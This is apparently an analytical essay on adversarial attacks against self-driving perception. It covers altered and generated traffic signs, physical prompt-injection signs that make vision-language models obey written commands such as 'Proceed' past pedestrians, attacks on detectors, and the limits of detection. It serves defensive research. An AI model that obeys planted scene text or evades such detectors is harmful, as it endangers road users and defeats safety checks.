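To compare attacks without a fleet of cars, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, measure the per-frame success f_i in each of N stretches, and calculate

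P(hiding succeeds) = Π f_i^(m/N), with m = d/(vt).

Here d is the distance from which the network normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed, t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign, and m is therefore the number of moments. On six research networks that the attacks hadn't been designed for, the three hiding attacks had an average per-frame success of 39.1 per cent. The formula gave an estimate of 12.6 per cent, much closer to the 6.67 per cent from the real cars. For the attack by Zhao and colleagues, it gave 12.4 per cent for the hiding version and 64.2 per cent for the appearing version.

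But memory can't explain all of the results on the cars. Car 1 had no memory, yet every attack on it failed. Car 2 kept stop signs in memory for at least a minute, but two attacks still hid the stop sign from it. The commercial networks may differ from the research networks in ways that make most attacks useless and a few very effective. Maps are an unlikely explanation, because no map would show a sign that researchers had just put up on a car park roof.

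### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

The formula is very sensitive to t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign. One second was enough, but Wang and colleagues did not test shorter times, so the true value of t may be much lower. If t is one second, a car approaching from 30 metres at 30 mph has about 2 moments, and a hiding attack with p = 0.9 succeeds 79 per cent of the time. If t is a twentieth of a second, or one frame from a typical camera, the car has about 45 moments and the attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range.

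Speed matters for the same reason. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If each moment lasts a second, a hiding attack with p = 0.9 would succeed on about 10 per cent of drives at the lower speed and 68 per cent at the higher one. The car park test may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks would work on a road against the cars with memory.

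The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the same network processes successive frames of the same pattern in much the same light. If the attack works at one moment, it will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, it works at every moment of a drive or at none, and the number of moments makes no difference. Hiding with p = 0.9 then succeeds on 90 per cent of drives instead of 12 per cent, and appearing with p = 0.1 succeeds on 10 per cent instead of 88 per cent. The rates for a real car probably lie between this case and full independence.

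The results on car 2 suggest that the moments are strongly dependent or that p is close to 1. Each drive has 22 one-second moments, so over three successful drives the car missed the sign 66 times in a row. If the moments were independent, p would have to be about 0.99 for this to happen even half the time.

Success also varies with distance. The 2018 attack hid the sign from the network it targeted in 56.8 per cent of frames overall, but this ranged from all frames taken from 25 to 30 metres away to only 10 per cent of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. If one detection at close range is enough to store the sign, the attack can't succeed on more than 10 per cent of approaches, whether or not the moments are independent. This variation makes hiding harder and appearing easier than they would be if p were always at its average, so it counteracts the effect of similar successive frames.

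An attack that makes a car misclassify a sign has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, and close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

A manufacturer could make appearing attacks harder by requiring agreement between frames. The research system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) accepts a speed limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames, with the same reading in at least 80 per cent of them. A false sign that the network detects in one frame out of ten would almost never pass this check, but one that it reads steadily for a second still would. The check also makes it easier to hide a real sign, because the attacker no longer has to suppress every detection.

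### Signs that aren't there

Later work on appearing attacks has been more successful. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art but that networks classify as traffic signs. They drove cars from two unnamed leading brands past the pictures ten times in each scenario. One picture made a 5 km/h speed limit appear on the display, and another produced a "children crossing" warning. The overall success rate was 97 per cent.

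The memory argument predicts the contrast with 6.67 per cent, but the comparison isn't clean because the cars, signs and methods were all different. The speed-limit picture also worked without memory, fooling a research network in 97.7 per cent of frames on a sunny day. The clearest test would be to run hiding and appearing attacks of similar per-frame strength on the same cars.

Ma and colleagues judged success by what a passenger saw on the display, and they don't report that either car braked. They demonstrated unnecessary stops only in simulation, where the car stopped in all ten runs with their picture and in none with the three older attacks they compared it with. An error in the sign reader doesn't always affect the driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of its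 targets but had no effect on the complete driving system, which included tracking, planning and control.

Of 121 people surveyed, only 21 per cent thought the pictures showed a real traffic sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. Only 41 per cent thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated stop signs without the word "STOP". Only 19 per cent of human judgements identified these as stop signs, but the network did so in 82 per cent of cases, which suggests that it relied much more on shape and colour than people do.

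Other attacks leave the sign untouched. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes how a small spinning infrared display in front of a real sign made research classifiers mislabel a 30 km/h limit as a 70 km/h limit or a ban on vehicles. With the lights off, they labeled the sign correctly. The physical tests used classifiers, and as Lu and colleagues argued in 2017, fooling a classifier doesn't show that the same attack would fool a detector. It shows even less about a complete car. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a robotaxi.

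### Use on public roads

The altered signs in these studies were made for research, and Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers. None of the studies documents anyone maliciously altering a sign on a public road to mislead an automated car. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has an entry on altered stop signs, but the entry contains press coverage of the 2017 experiment.

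*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, so there may be little reason to attempt such an attack. Ordinary damage is far more common and usually less harmful to the network. In Fail2Drive, snow and stickers not designed to fool a network did not affect three of four simulated drivers.

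The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A driver who sees the wrong limit on the dashboard will probably ignore it or blame the car. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti, so a road crew that found something similar would probably just clean the sign.

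## Written commands on signs and models that can read

Stickers on a stop sign can cause a network to misread it, but a vision-language model can also go wrong when it reads a sign correctly. If someone holds up a board with the word "Proceed" in front of a car that has stopped for pedestrians, the model may treat the word as an order.

### Why developers want cars that can read

Drivers follow written instructions that no list of standard signs fully covers. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk about Waymo's work, Vanhoucke gives the example of a user asking a model whether the car can park in a particular spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday. The model answers that it can, for up to an hour. A network that only sorts signs into types would need a separate type for every combination of days and hours.

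Training on text and images from outside driving may also help in situations that driving data doesn't cover. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) says vision-language models adapt better to new places and unfamiliar traffic rules. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) provides some evidence from a walking robot. The researchers digitally erased instructions such as "Do Not Walk on Path" from photographs of signs, leaving only "DANGER" or "WARNING". The model still used the rest of the scene to work out what to avoid.

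Vision-language models may even be a partial defense against altered traffic signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that they handled adversarial signs they had not seen before well, and tries to transfer some of that robustness to networks small enough to run in real time.

### How a description becomes an order

Text in a picture has misled these models for years. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the classic case, in which CLIP classified an object as whatever was handwritten on its label. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

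Those were errors about what an object is. In a prompt injection, text that the model should treat as information changes what it does. The usual design makes this possible. A vision-language model's output y depends on an image I and a written prompt p, roughly as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)),

where f_v and f_t convert the image and the prompt into the same kind of internal numbers, and the language model f_l combines them. The developer's orders arrive through p and a stranger's sign arrives through I, but f_l has no built-in rule that only p may give orders. It has to learn the difference, and it may learn it badly.

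Language can change the path a driving model plans. *GridDriver* (2026) kept the camera frames and the driving model fixed and changed only the typed text. Reversing a turn instruction shifted the path towards the newly instructed side. Instructions to make an impossible turn hardly changed the distance the model planned to drive, but they still shifted the path slightly sideways. The text came through the model's normal text input, so the experiment doesn't show that a roadside sign would have the same effect.

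### CHAI: signs that gave orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs directly by using them to attack a drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing, a drone searching for a police car, a driving agent called DriveLM, and a small robotic vehicle. Two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, made the decisions. DriveLM takes six camera images, asks the model a series of questions about the scene, and then asks for an action such as braking or turning left.

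The attacker could not see inside the model or touch the vehicle, but knew the task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and could test signs on the model beforehand. The attacker did not know the exact image the vehicle would capture, so each sign had to work across several images.

For DriveLM, Burbano and colleagues inserted signs digitally into real street photographs from nuScenes. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.8 per cent of the time on the images used to develop the signs, and about as often on new images. For the small vehicle, they printed the signs and placed a second vehicle in its way, so the right command was to stop.

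| Test | Model | Attacker's action chosen, no sign | Attacker's action chosen, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
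| Small vehicle, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On DriveLM, InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's action in 51 per cent of cases with the sign and in a third of cases without it. The sign therefore added only 18 points, a much weaker result than the 51 per cent figure alone implies, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points. GPT-4o was more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

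In one case, GPT-4o noted the other vehicle and the risk of a collision in its written explanation, but still told its own vehicle to go forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another test, a real stop sign was also in view, but the model followed the attacker's sign and turned left.

The comparison method was SceneTAP, an earlier attack that designs text for one known image. On the landing task with GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded 6 per cent of the time and CHAI 73 per cent. On the police-car task, the rates were 77 and 92 per cent, so the paper's claim of a tenfold improvement applies only to some tasks.

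### Signs that failed

A written command on a sign often failed to change the model's decision. In one DriveLM scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the model correctly chose to stop despite a sign with the words "Go Onward". A sign with the word "Proceed" also failed, but a second "Proceed" sign that differed only in its colours made the model drive on.

The averages show the same pattern. When the attacker wanted DriveLM to proceed, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 66 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 84 per cent for signs whose appearance the researchers had also tuned. On the landing task, the rates were 26 per cent for plain signs and 73 per cent for tuned ones. Overall, the wording still mattered more than the appearance. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the researchers don't fully understand why appearance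 makes such a difference.

A casual attacker with a marker pen would therefore probably fail more often than these percentages indicate. The models' sensitivity to colour is less reassuring, because a person who understood that a stranger's sign has no authority over a crossing full of pedestrians would ignore it whatever its colour.

### What the tests leave out

None of these systems was a production robotaxi. The DriveLM tests used general-purpose models that hadn't been trained specifically to drive, and Burbano and colleagues left models with such training to future work. The DriveLM tests were also open-loop, because they used still photographs. The results for the small vehicle also seem to count commands given in response to photographs, rather than measure a collision rate.

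The tests of the small vehicle also lacked a useful control. In the runs without an attack, the researchers removed both the text and the object that carried the sign. A harmless message in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the words.

Waymo's design gives a sign less direct control. Waymo describes its vision-language model as a source of "hints", but its system diagram shows the model's text and rationales among the decoder's inputs, so misleading text could still influence a proposed path. The checking layer then tests the path against physical limits and traffic laws. It should reject a path through a pedestrian, regardless of the sign's text, but it might well accept an unnecessary detour, which is legal and collision-free.

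Later work has relaxed some of CHAI's assumptions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the deployed system responds. Their signs succeeded 70 to 98 per cent of the time across ten models in simulation, and more than 80 per cent on a ground vehicle with a camera. Newer general models remain vulnerable. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), attacks using text in images succeeded against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in 47 per cent of cases and against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent, though the tasks did not involve driving.

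There is less evidence on newer driving models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words, but did so by corrupting their typed input. It calls defences for such models largely unexplored. Its own defence corrects spelling, spacing and punctuation before the text reaches the model. This worked well against corrupted input but would do nothing about a false sign without such errors.

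### Telling the model to ignore text

The best measurements of defences come from work on a robot arm. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) had three models plan how to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets while a printed note lay on the table. They tried 20 misleading notes and a control note that wished the reader a nice day. The control note never caused the errors that the misleading notes were meant to cause.

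They split each model's failure rate into two parts:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys | it mentions the note).

For GPT-4o, this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27 per cent. The formula works because the model's reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks. They then tried three defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it in a separate call whether the plan followed the original command, and covering all text before the model received the image.

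| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys when it mentions it | Attack success, no defence | Told to ignore text | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three defences helped a great deal, and none made the arm worse at sorting, but the arm never needed to read anything. In a car, covering all text would hide every detour notice from the model along with the prankster's sign, which would remove much of the reason for using a model that can read.

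The averages understate how worrying the remaining failures are for driving. Even after the instruction to ignore text, GPT-4o always obeyed two notes when its command included the full sorting rules. These were a note that the blue basket was disabled and a note not to use it. The equivalent on a road is "Road closed", which a car usually ought to obey. Notes that imitated a system, operator or safety message were also the most successful kind with GPT-4o and Gemini, working 57 to 80 per cent of the time depending on the command, whereas plain labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked. Training a model to distrust official-sounding text could therefore make it distrust genuine roadworks signs, which are also safety messages.

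Instructions to ignore text worked less well in *Extended to Reality* (2026), which placed text in three-dimensional scenes. Between 39 and 49 per cent of attacks still succeeded against two defences of this kind. *Repeat-After-Me* tested similar instructions, image compression and a filter that extracts and screens the text, but only on images designed to attack undefended models. Samarakoon and colleagues likewise used a fixed set of notes. An attacker who knew about any of these defences might do better against it.

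### The road worker and the prankster

A water main bursts, and the first worker to arrive writes "Road flooded, turn left" on a board. The next day a prankster props up an identical board on a dry street. The camera images may contain nothing that distinguishes the two situations. A car that obeys both boards is open to manipulation, but it may drive into the water if it ignores them. The model has read both boards correctly, so better reading can't solve this. It doesn't have information about who wrote them and whether that person had the right to direct traffic.

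Other computer systems decide which commands to obey by checking who gave them. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication depends on a known set of trusted people, such as the members of a household who use a smart speaker. No such set exists for the people who might put up a sign on a public street. Robot researchers sometimes tell the model where an instruction came from. In the decision test in *CATWAY* (2026), some instructions come with a line of text naming their source, and the model should reject any instruction that doesn't come from an authorised person. A car that comes across a board leaning on a lamp post isn't told who put it there.

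*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends labelling every piece of information with its source, its level of authority and the influence it is allowed to have. Text in the surroundings could then inform the robot's picture of the scene but not override the authenticated user's goal. This rule is sensible for a warehouse, but it is too strict for a road if the goal includes the route, since a genuine closure has to override the passenger's chosen route. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a more useful distinction, between trusted rules and untrusted content. A sign could then change the route but not the rule against hitting people.

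Recognising a person with authority would not be enough by itself either, as Waymo's recall over police hand signals suggests.

### Checking a sign against everything else

A car can check a sign's text against other sources, most directly a map or a live feed of roadworks. In the United States, road authorities can use a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, to publish that a lane is closed or shifted. If they also signed their messages digitally, a car could verify who had sent them. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* suggests radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings for signs that a camera can't see properly. But a missing record is weak evidence that a sign is false. The burst main won't be in any feed for the first few minutes, and Waymo's cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix even though the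 roadworks were planned.

The other sensors are most useful when the text contradicts something they can measure. Lidar still detects the pedestrians in front of a "Proceed" sign, but on an open street it detects nothing that conflicts with "turn left". Cones, barriers and a works van make a closure more believable, though a determined attacker could put out cones too.

Official signs also have a standard form and position, set out in the United States by the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. A car could give more weight to a sign that follows the manual than to a handwritten board. This would stop casual pranks, but the car would also give less weight to a real warning from a worker who had no time to fetch an official sign, and anyone can copy an official sign. Genuine signs can be hard to read, too. Blur, glare and the flicker of electronic message boards can leave the camera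 with only part of a message. If the camera misses the last two words of "Road closed to lorries", the sign appears to close the road to all traffic.

### Limiting what text can do

A developer can also restrict the actions that text may trigger. The trade-off is the same as for a fallback after a novelty alarm. If g is the probability that a sign is genuine, B the harm avoided by obeying a genuine one and L the harm caused by obeying a false one, the car should obey if

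gB > (1 − g)L.

With a "Road flooded, turn left" sign, ignoring a genuine warning may flood the car (B), while obeying a fake one may waste a few minutes (L), so the car should turn even if g is fairly low. With a "Proceed" sign at an occupied crossing, ignoring a genuine instruction causes a short delay (B), while obeying a fake one may kill someone (L). If L is a million times B, the car should obey only if g is above 0.999999, and no roadside board can justify that much confidence. In both cases, the car can act sensibly without finding out who wrote the sign.

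This suggests letting unverified text make the car slow down, stop or choose another legal road, but never cancel braking for a person or raise the car's speed above the known limit. Driving in the oncoming lane may be the only way past a real road crew, so the car could follow an instruction to do so once it has stronger evidence, such as cones that mark out the lane or confirmation from a remote worker.

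The restriction must be enforced outside the language model, because a model that a sign has misled may also misapply its own rules. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a work-zone planner built this way. One part proposes 120 paths based on the visible road surface, cones and barriers. A vision-language model identifies the closed side and sketches its own path, which is used only to help rank the 120 proposals. If the chosen path crosses a line of cones or enters the closed side, a final check based on the American manual can replace it with a similar one. If the language model fails to give a usable answer, the planner continues without it.

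On 2,306 recorded work-zone scenes, this reduced the average path error by 8.3 per cent and violations of the hard constraints by 37 per cent, compared with the same planner without the language model. It was wise not to let the model set the final path, because 2.25 per cent of its own sketches ended on the side it had identified as closed, even though its identifications were correct 92.7 per cent of the time. The tests were open-loop, ignored speed and did not include misleading signs. A false sign could still affect the ranking, and it could also cause errors in the final check, which relies partly on the model's identification of the closed side.

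An attacker can also do some harm even when the car's actions are limited. A false "Road closed" sign can send every passing car down the same side street until it jams, and a sign that makes a car stop could help someone rob the passenger. The value of g can also change. If false signs became common, or if an attacker chose a place where a wrong turn was unusually dangerous, a rule that had worked well for genuine roadworks could start to work badly.

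## Detecting attacks, and the limits of detection

Limiting what roadside text can make a car do works whether or not the text is genuine. Detecting an attack is harder, because the detector must raise an alarm when, and only when, someone has tampered with the car's camera input. Many detectors look for contradictions, such as an object moving in a way that doesn't fit its label.

### A person that moves like a car

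Suppose a screen on a van's rear doors shows a pattern that makes the following car's network label the van as a person. On a motorway, the car might brake hard. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which compares the label with the van's movement.

The car's object detector draws a box round the van in every frame and gives it a label c. A tracker links the boxes into a track. Each box b consists of four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. PercepGuard passes the boxes one at a time to a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary g of the track and updates it with each new box:

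g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1}).

A final layer uses the latest summary to predict which type of object, c′, usually moves like this. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and tends to drift towards the edge of the picture as the car drives past, while the box of a vehicle ahead is wider and stays near the centre. PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from c. It never processes the picture itself, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

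Five bounding boxes are enough for a decision, and Man and colleagues say a camera with 30 frames a second captures them in 0.17 seconds. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so the five boxes covered nearly a second of movement. Five boxes from a faster camera would cover much less movement.

PercepGuard's network was trained and tested on BDD100K, a collection of real American driving videos, and misjudged 5 per cent of ordinary tracks. In the attacks, a patch on a car made the object detector label the car as a person. PercepGuard caught more than 99 per cent of these attacks when the attacker did not know about it. An adaptive attacker designs the patch to change the detector's bounding boxes as well as the label. If one car follows another and both are travelling at 30 mph, the car in front hardly moves in the picture, so the attacker mainly has to make its box tall and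 narrow. The track then resembles that of a pedestrian in front of a stationary car.

To close this gap, Man and colleagues added the car's speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs. They tested this version in CARLA. All the attacks in the table are adaptive, and the images are 416 by 416 pixels.

| Data | Speeds included? | What the attacker alters | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
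| Real videos | No | Patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 98.7% |
| Real videos | No | Patch of 40 by 40 pixels | 90.3% |
| Real videos | No | Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | 85.7% |
| Real videos | No | More than half the picture | 42.4% |
| CARLA | Yes | Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | 99.4% |
| CARLA | Yes | The same patch, and lidar | 97.9% |
| CARLA | Yes | The same patch, and the speed sensor | 85.3% |
| CARLA | Yes | The same patch, lidar and the speed sensor | 72.7% |

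The paper's headline result combines 99 per cent detection of adaptive attacks in CARLA, where the false-alarm rate was 8 per cent, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on the real videos, where detection fell as low as 86 per cent for patches. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the speeds, because the videos and the types of object changed too. Still, detection dropped back to 85 per cent once the attacker could falsify the speed sensor, so the speeds probably explain much of the gain.

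For a physical test, the researchers fixed a 40-inch screen to a pickup truck, or aimed a projector at the truck, and filmed it from a car behind. People drove both vehicles, and PercepGuard analysed the recordings afterwards. It caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, which is a believable speed for a pedestrian. The adaptive patches in this test were equivalent to the smallest size in the table, which PercepGuard handled best.

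Man and colleagues did not test unusual but benign scenes separately. Some of their attacks were photographs of people on the screen, so a van with a photograph of its owner on the back could set off the same alarm. Their closest test of a benign shift was training the network on CARLA and running it on the real videos, which raised the false-alarm rate to 17 per cent.

PercepGuard can't detect a hiding attack, because an object that the car never detects has no track to check. It is also weak against attacks that shift an object's bounding boxes slightly without changing its label. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes.

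### Two networks that should agree

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, need only a single frame. They run two networks on it. One draws boxes round objects, and the other, a segmentation network, marks the pixels that belong to each object. A box and a marked object count as a match if they overlap sufficiently, for example by half their combined area, and have the same label. The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the boxes that have a match and the share of the marked objects that do. For M matches among N_det boxes and N_seg marked objects, this simplifies to

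C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

With 10 boxes, 8 marked objects and 7 matches, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The detector labels the image as attacked if C falls below a threshold.

The main test used 1,000 BDD100K images and digital attacks that could change every pixel by up to 6 per cent of its range. The AUROC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of networks and reached 0.999 for the best pairs, which were closely related networks. An attack on one of these networks is likely to damage the other too, but the damage took different forms. For example, an attack could fill one network's output with false motorcycles and riders and add far fewer to the other's, which brought C close to zero. Unrelated networks agreed less than related ones on clean images and more on attacked images, so clean and attacked images were harder to tell apart.

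Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack to fool both networks and make their errors match. For the pair they examined, the average C was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the box network, 0.34 when it targeted both, and 0.52 for the adaptive attack. The AUROC against the adaptive attack was still 0.95. However, they designed the attack to make the networks' preliminary outputs similar, before duplicate objects are discarded, rather than to raise C directly. They acknowledge that a better attack is possible.

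These attacks also ruined almost all of the networks' output; even the adaptive one cut the box network's accuracy score from 29.8 to 1.2. An attacker who wants a car to miss one pedestrian doesn't need to do that much damage. If both networks find 20 objects and an attack removes one from one network's output, C is 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean images. The method caught a physical patch that disrupted the detection of traffic signs, but the main results don't show how well it detects small, targeted changes in a busy scene.

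The benign images were all ordinary. Two networks can also disagree about a horse-drawn cart or shapes in fog, and the test doesn't show how often that would cause a false alarm.

### Four labels for every frame

An end-to-end policy may produce no boxes or labels to compare, so *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) works directly on the camera images. It recognises three attacks: sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and small digital changes that create ghost objects.

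Sahu and colleagues first measured how much harm these attacks do in CARLA. TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 when they blurred every frame, and to 36 when they blurred about two frames a second. Each score seems to come from a single drive along one 1,130-metre route. Some scores make little sense, such as those of a second policy, Interfuser, which scored 74 with no attack and 100 under several attacks. Blurring every frame was clearly disastrous, but the smaller differences could be due to chance.

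The detector receives six images, the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer then compares the three overlapping views, another compares the two frames, and a final layer chooses one of four labels: benign, blur, interference or ghost objects. Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were benign. It labelled every test example correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds each. An existing detector, CyberDet, was right 98.1 per cent of the time, so the test can't have been very difficult.

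The test did not include unusual but benign inputs. Rain on the lens or a rough road can also blur an image, and AD² must assign that image one of its four labels. It may well classify it as a sound attack, because Sahu and colleagues simulated that attack by blurring images. A new kind of attack would present the same problem, since AD² has no label for it.

The AD² paper did not test an adaptive attacker either, on the grounds that evading AD² would take extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That argument is reasonable for the blur and interference attacks, but it doesn't cover the ghost objects, which an attacker computes digitally.

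Sahu and colleagues checked whether the attacked frames stood out from clean ones without training on the attacks. The blurred frames stood out only partly, and the other two kinds were mixed in with the clean frames, so novelty detection would not have been an adequate substitute for training on the attacks.

### When nearly every input is innocent

An alarm from any of these systems is evidence of an inconsistency or distortion, which may not come from an attack. The detector in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs, from a distribution Q, with a reference set of clean images, from a distribution P. It measures how different the two sets are, then repeatedly shuffles all the images together, splits them at random and measures again. It raises an alarm if the original difference exceeds all but a share α of the shuffled ones. This limits the false alarm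 rate to α as long as innocent inputs come from P. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the test can only establish that P and Q differ, so it may also flag a harmless change. For example, ten consecutive frames from a drive all show one street in one kind of light, so they would differ from a varied reference set even without an attack.

As with novelty alarms, the rarity of real cases makes this much worse. Let π be the share of inputs that are malicious, t the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

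P(attack | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If one tracked object in 100,000 is malicious, 10 million objects include 100 malicious ones. At PercepGuard's headline detection rate (t = 0.99) and false-alarm rate (f = 0.05), it catches 99 of them and raises about 500,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 objects, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is a real attack. PercepGuard achieved the 99 per cent detection rate in CARLA, where its false-alarm rate was 8 per cent. At that false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 8,100 is a real attack.

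The rate of one malicious object in 100,000 is an assumption, and it may be too high, since none of the studies of altered signs documented a malicious case on a public road. If one object in 10 million is malicious, about one alarm in 500,000 is real.

If one object in 100,000 is malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real, which is 5,000 times lower than the current rate. A car that tracks 500 objects an hour would currently get about 25 false alarms an hour.

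AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 benign examples, but by the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent. At that rate, only about one alarm in 170 would be real. The examples also came from a single route, so they are not independent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 independent benign examples without a false alarm.

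Requiring several detectors to agree would greatly reduce false alarms with each added detector if their mistakes were independent. If each detector also had PercepGuard's headline figures, one joint alarm in about 260 would be real with two detectors, and one in 14 with three. But an unusual scene is likely to confuse several detectors at once. For example, the photograph on the back of the van could make two vision networks disagree and also give the van a label that doesn't fit its movement.

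### Attackers who aim at the detector

The base rate would matter less if detectors reliably caught the attacks that do occur. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated every one. Some were networks trained to recognise altered images, others compared statistical properties of images or of a network's internal features, and one checked whether a network's answer stayed the same when random parts of the network were switched off.

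An attacker creates an adversarial image by adjusting it step by step until the network errs. An attacker who knows the detector can keep adjusting the image until the network errs and the detector accepts it. Against such attacks, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two gave a worthwhile amount only on simple images. Six did much worse than their developers believed even against a stronger attack that ignored the detector.

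A detector can appear to work because of a quirk in the test data. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels along the border are nearly always blank, and typical attacks changed them slightly. One detector relied on this difference, which has nothing to do with attacks in general. It could no longer detect attacks on small colour photographs, where the difference disappeared.

Carlini and Wagner used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and their attacker could change each pixel separately. Detectors have also improved since then. One of the ten detectors they tested applied a statistical test to batches of images, and it failed even on a batch of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues use a more refined test of the same kind. They report that it almost always detects attacks with batches of ten, and that it does well against an adaptive attack they designed themselves. This is progress, but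 several of the earlier detectors had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Carlini and Wagner's results don't rule out that a new detector could work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Tramèr proved that anyone who can reliably detect attacks of a given size can also, with unlimited computing time, correctly classify images under attacks half as large. This is surprising because noticing that an image is suspicious seems easier than saying what it really shows.

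Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two images, and let f be a network with a detector attached. For each image, f either outputs a label or rejects the image. It is robust at distance ε around a clean image x with the true label y if two conditions hold:

- f gives x the label y.
- For every image within distance ε of x, f either outputs y or rejects the image.

The new classifier, g, has no option to reject. Given an image z, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

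1. Run f on z. If f outputs a label, output the same label.
2. If f rejects z, search for any image x′ within distance ε/2 of z that f accepts, and output the label that f gives to x′.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

The claim is that if f is robust at distance ε around x, then g is right on every image z within ε/2 of x.

Suppose first that f accepts z. Since z is within ε/2 of x, it is also within ε of x, where f never outputs a wrong label. The output is therefore y.

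Now suppose that f rejects z. The search can't come back empty, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of z, and f accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead. But the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour, gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of x, and since f accepts x′, f must label it y. The classifier outputs y in this case too, which completes the proof.

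A number line illustrates the same argument, with the clean image at 0 and ε equal to 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4, where f rejects it, the search covers everything from 0 to 8. These points are all within 8 of the clean image, so any that f accepts have the right label. Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea, so a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

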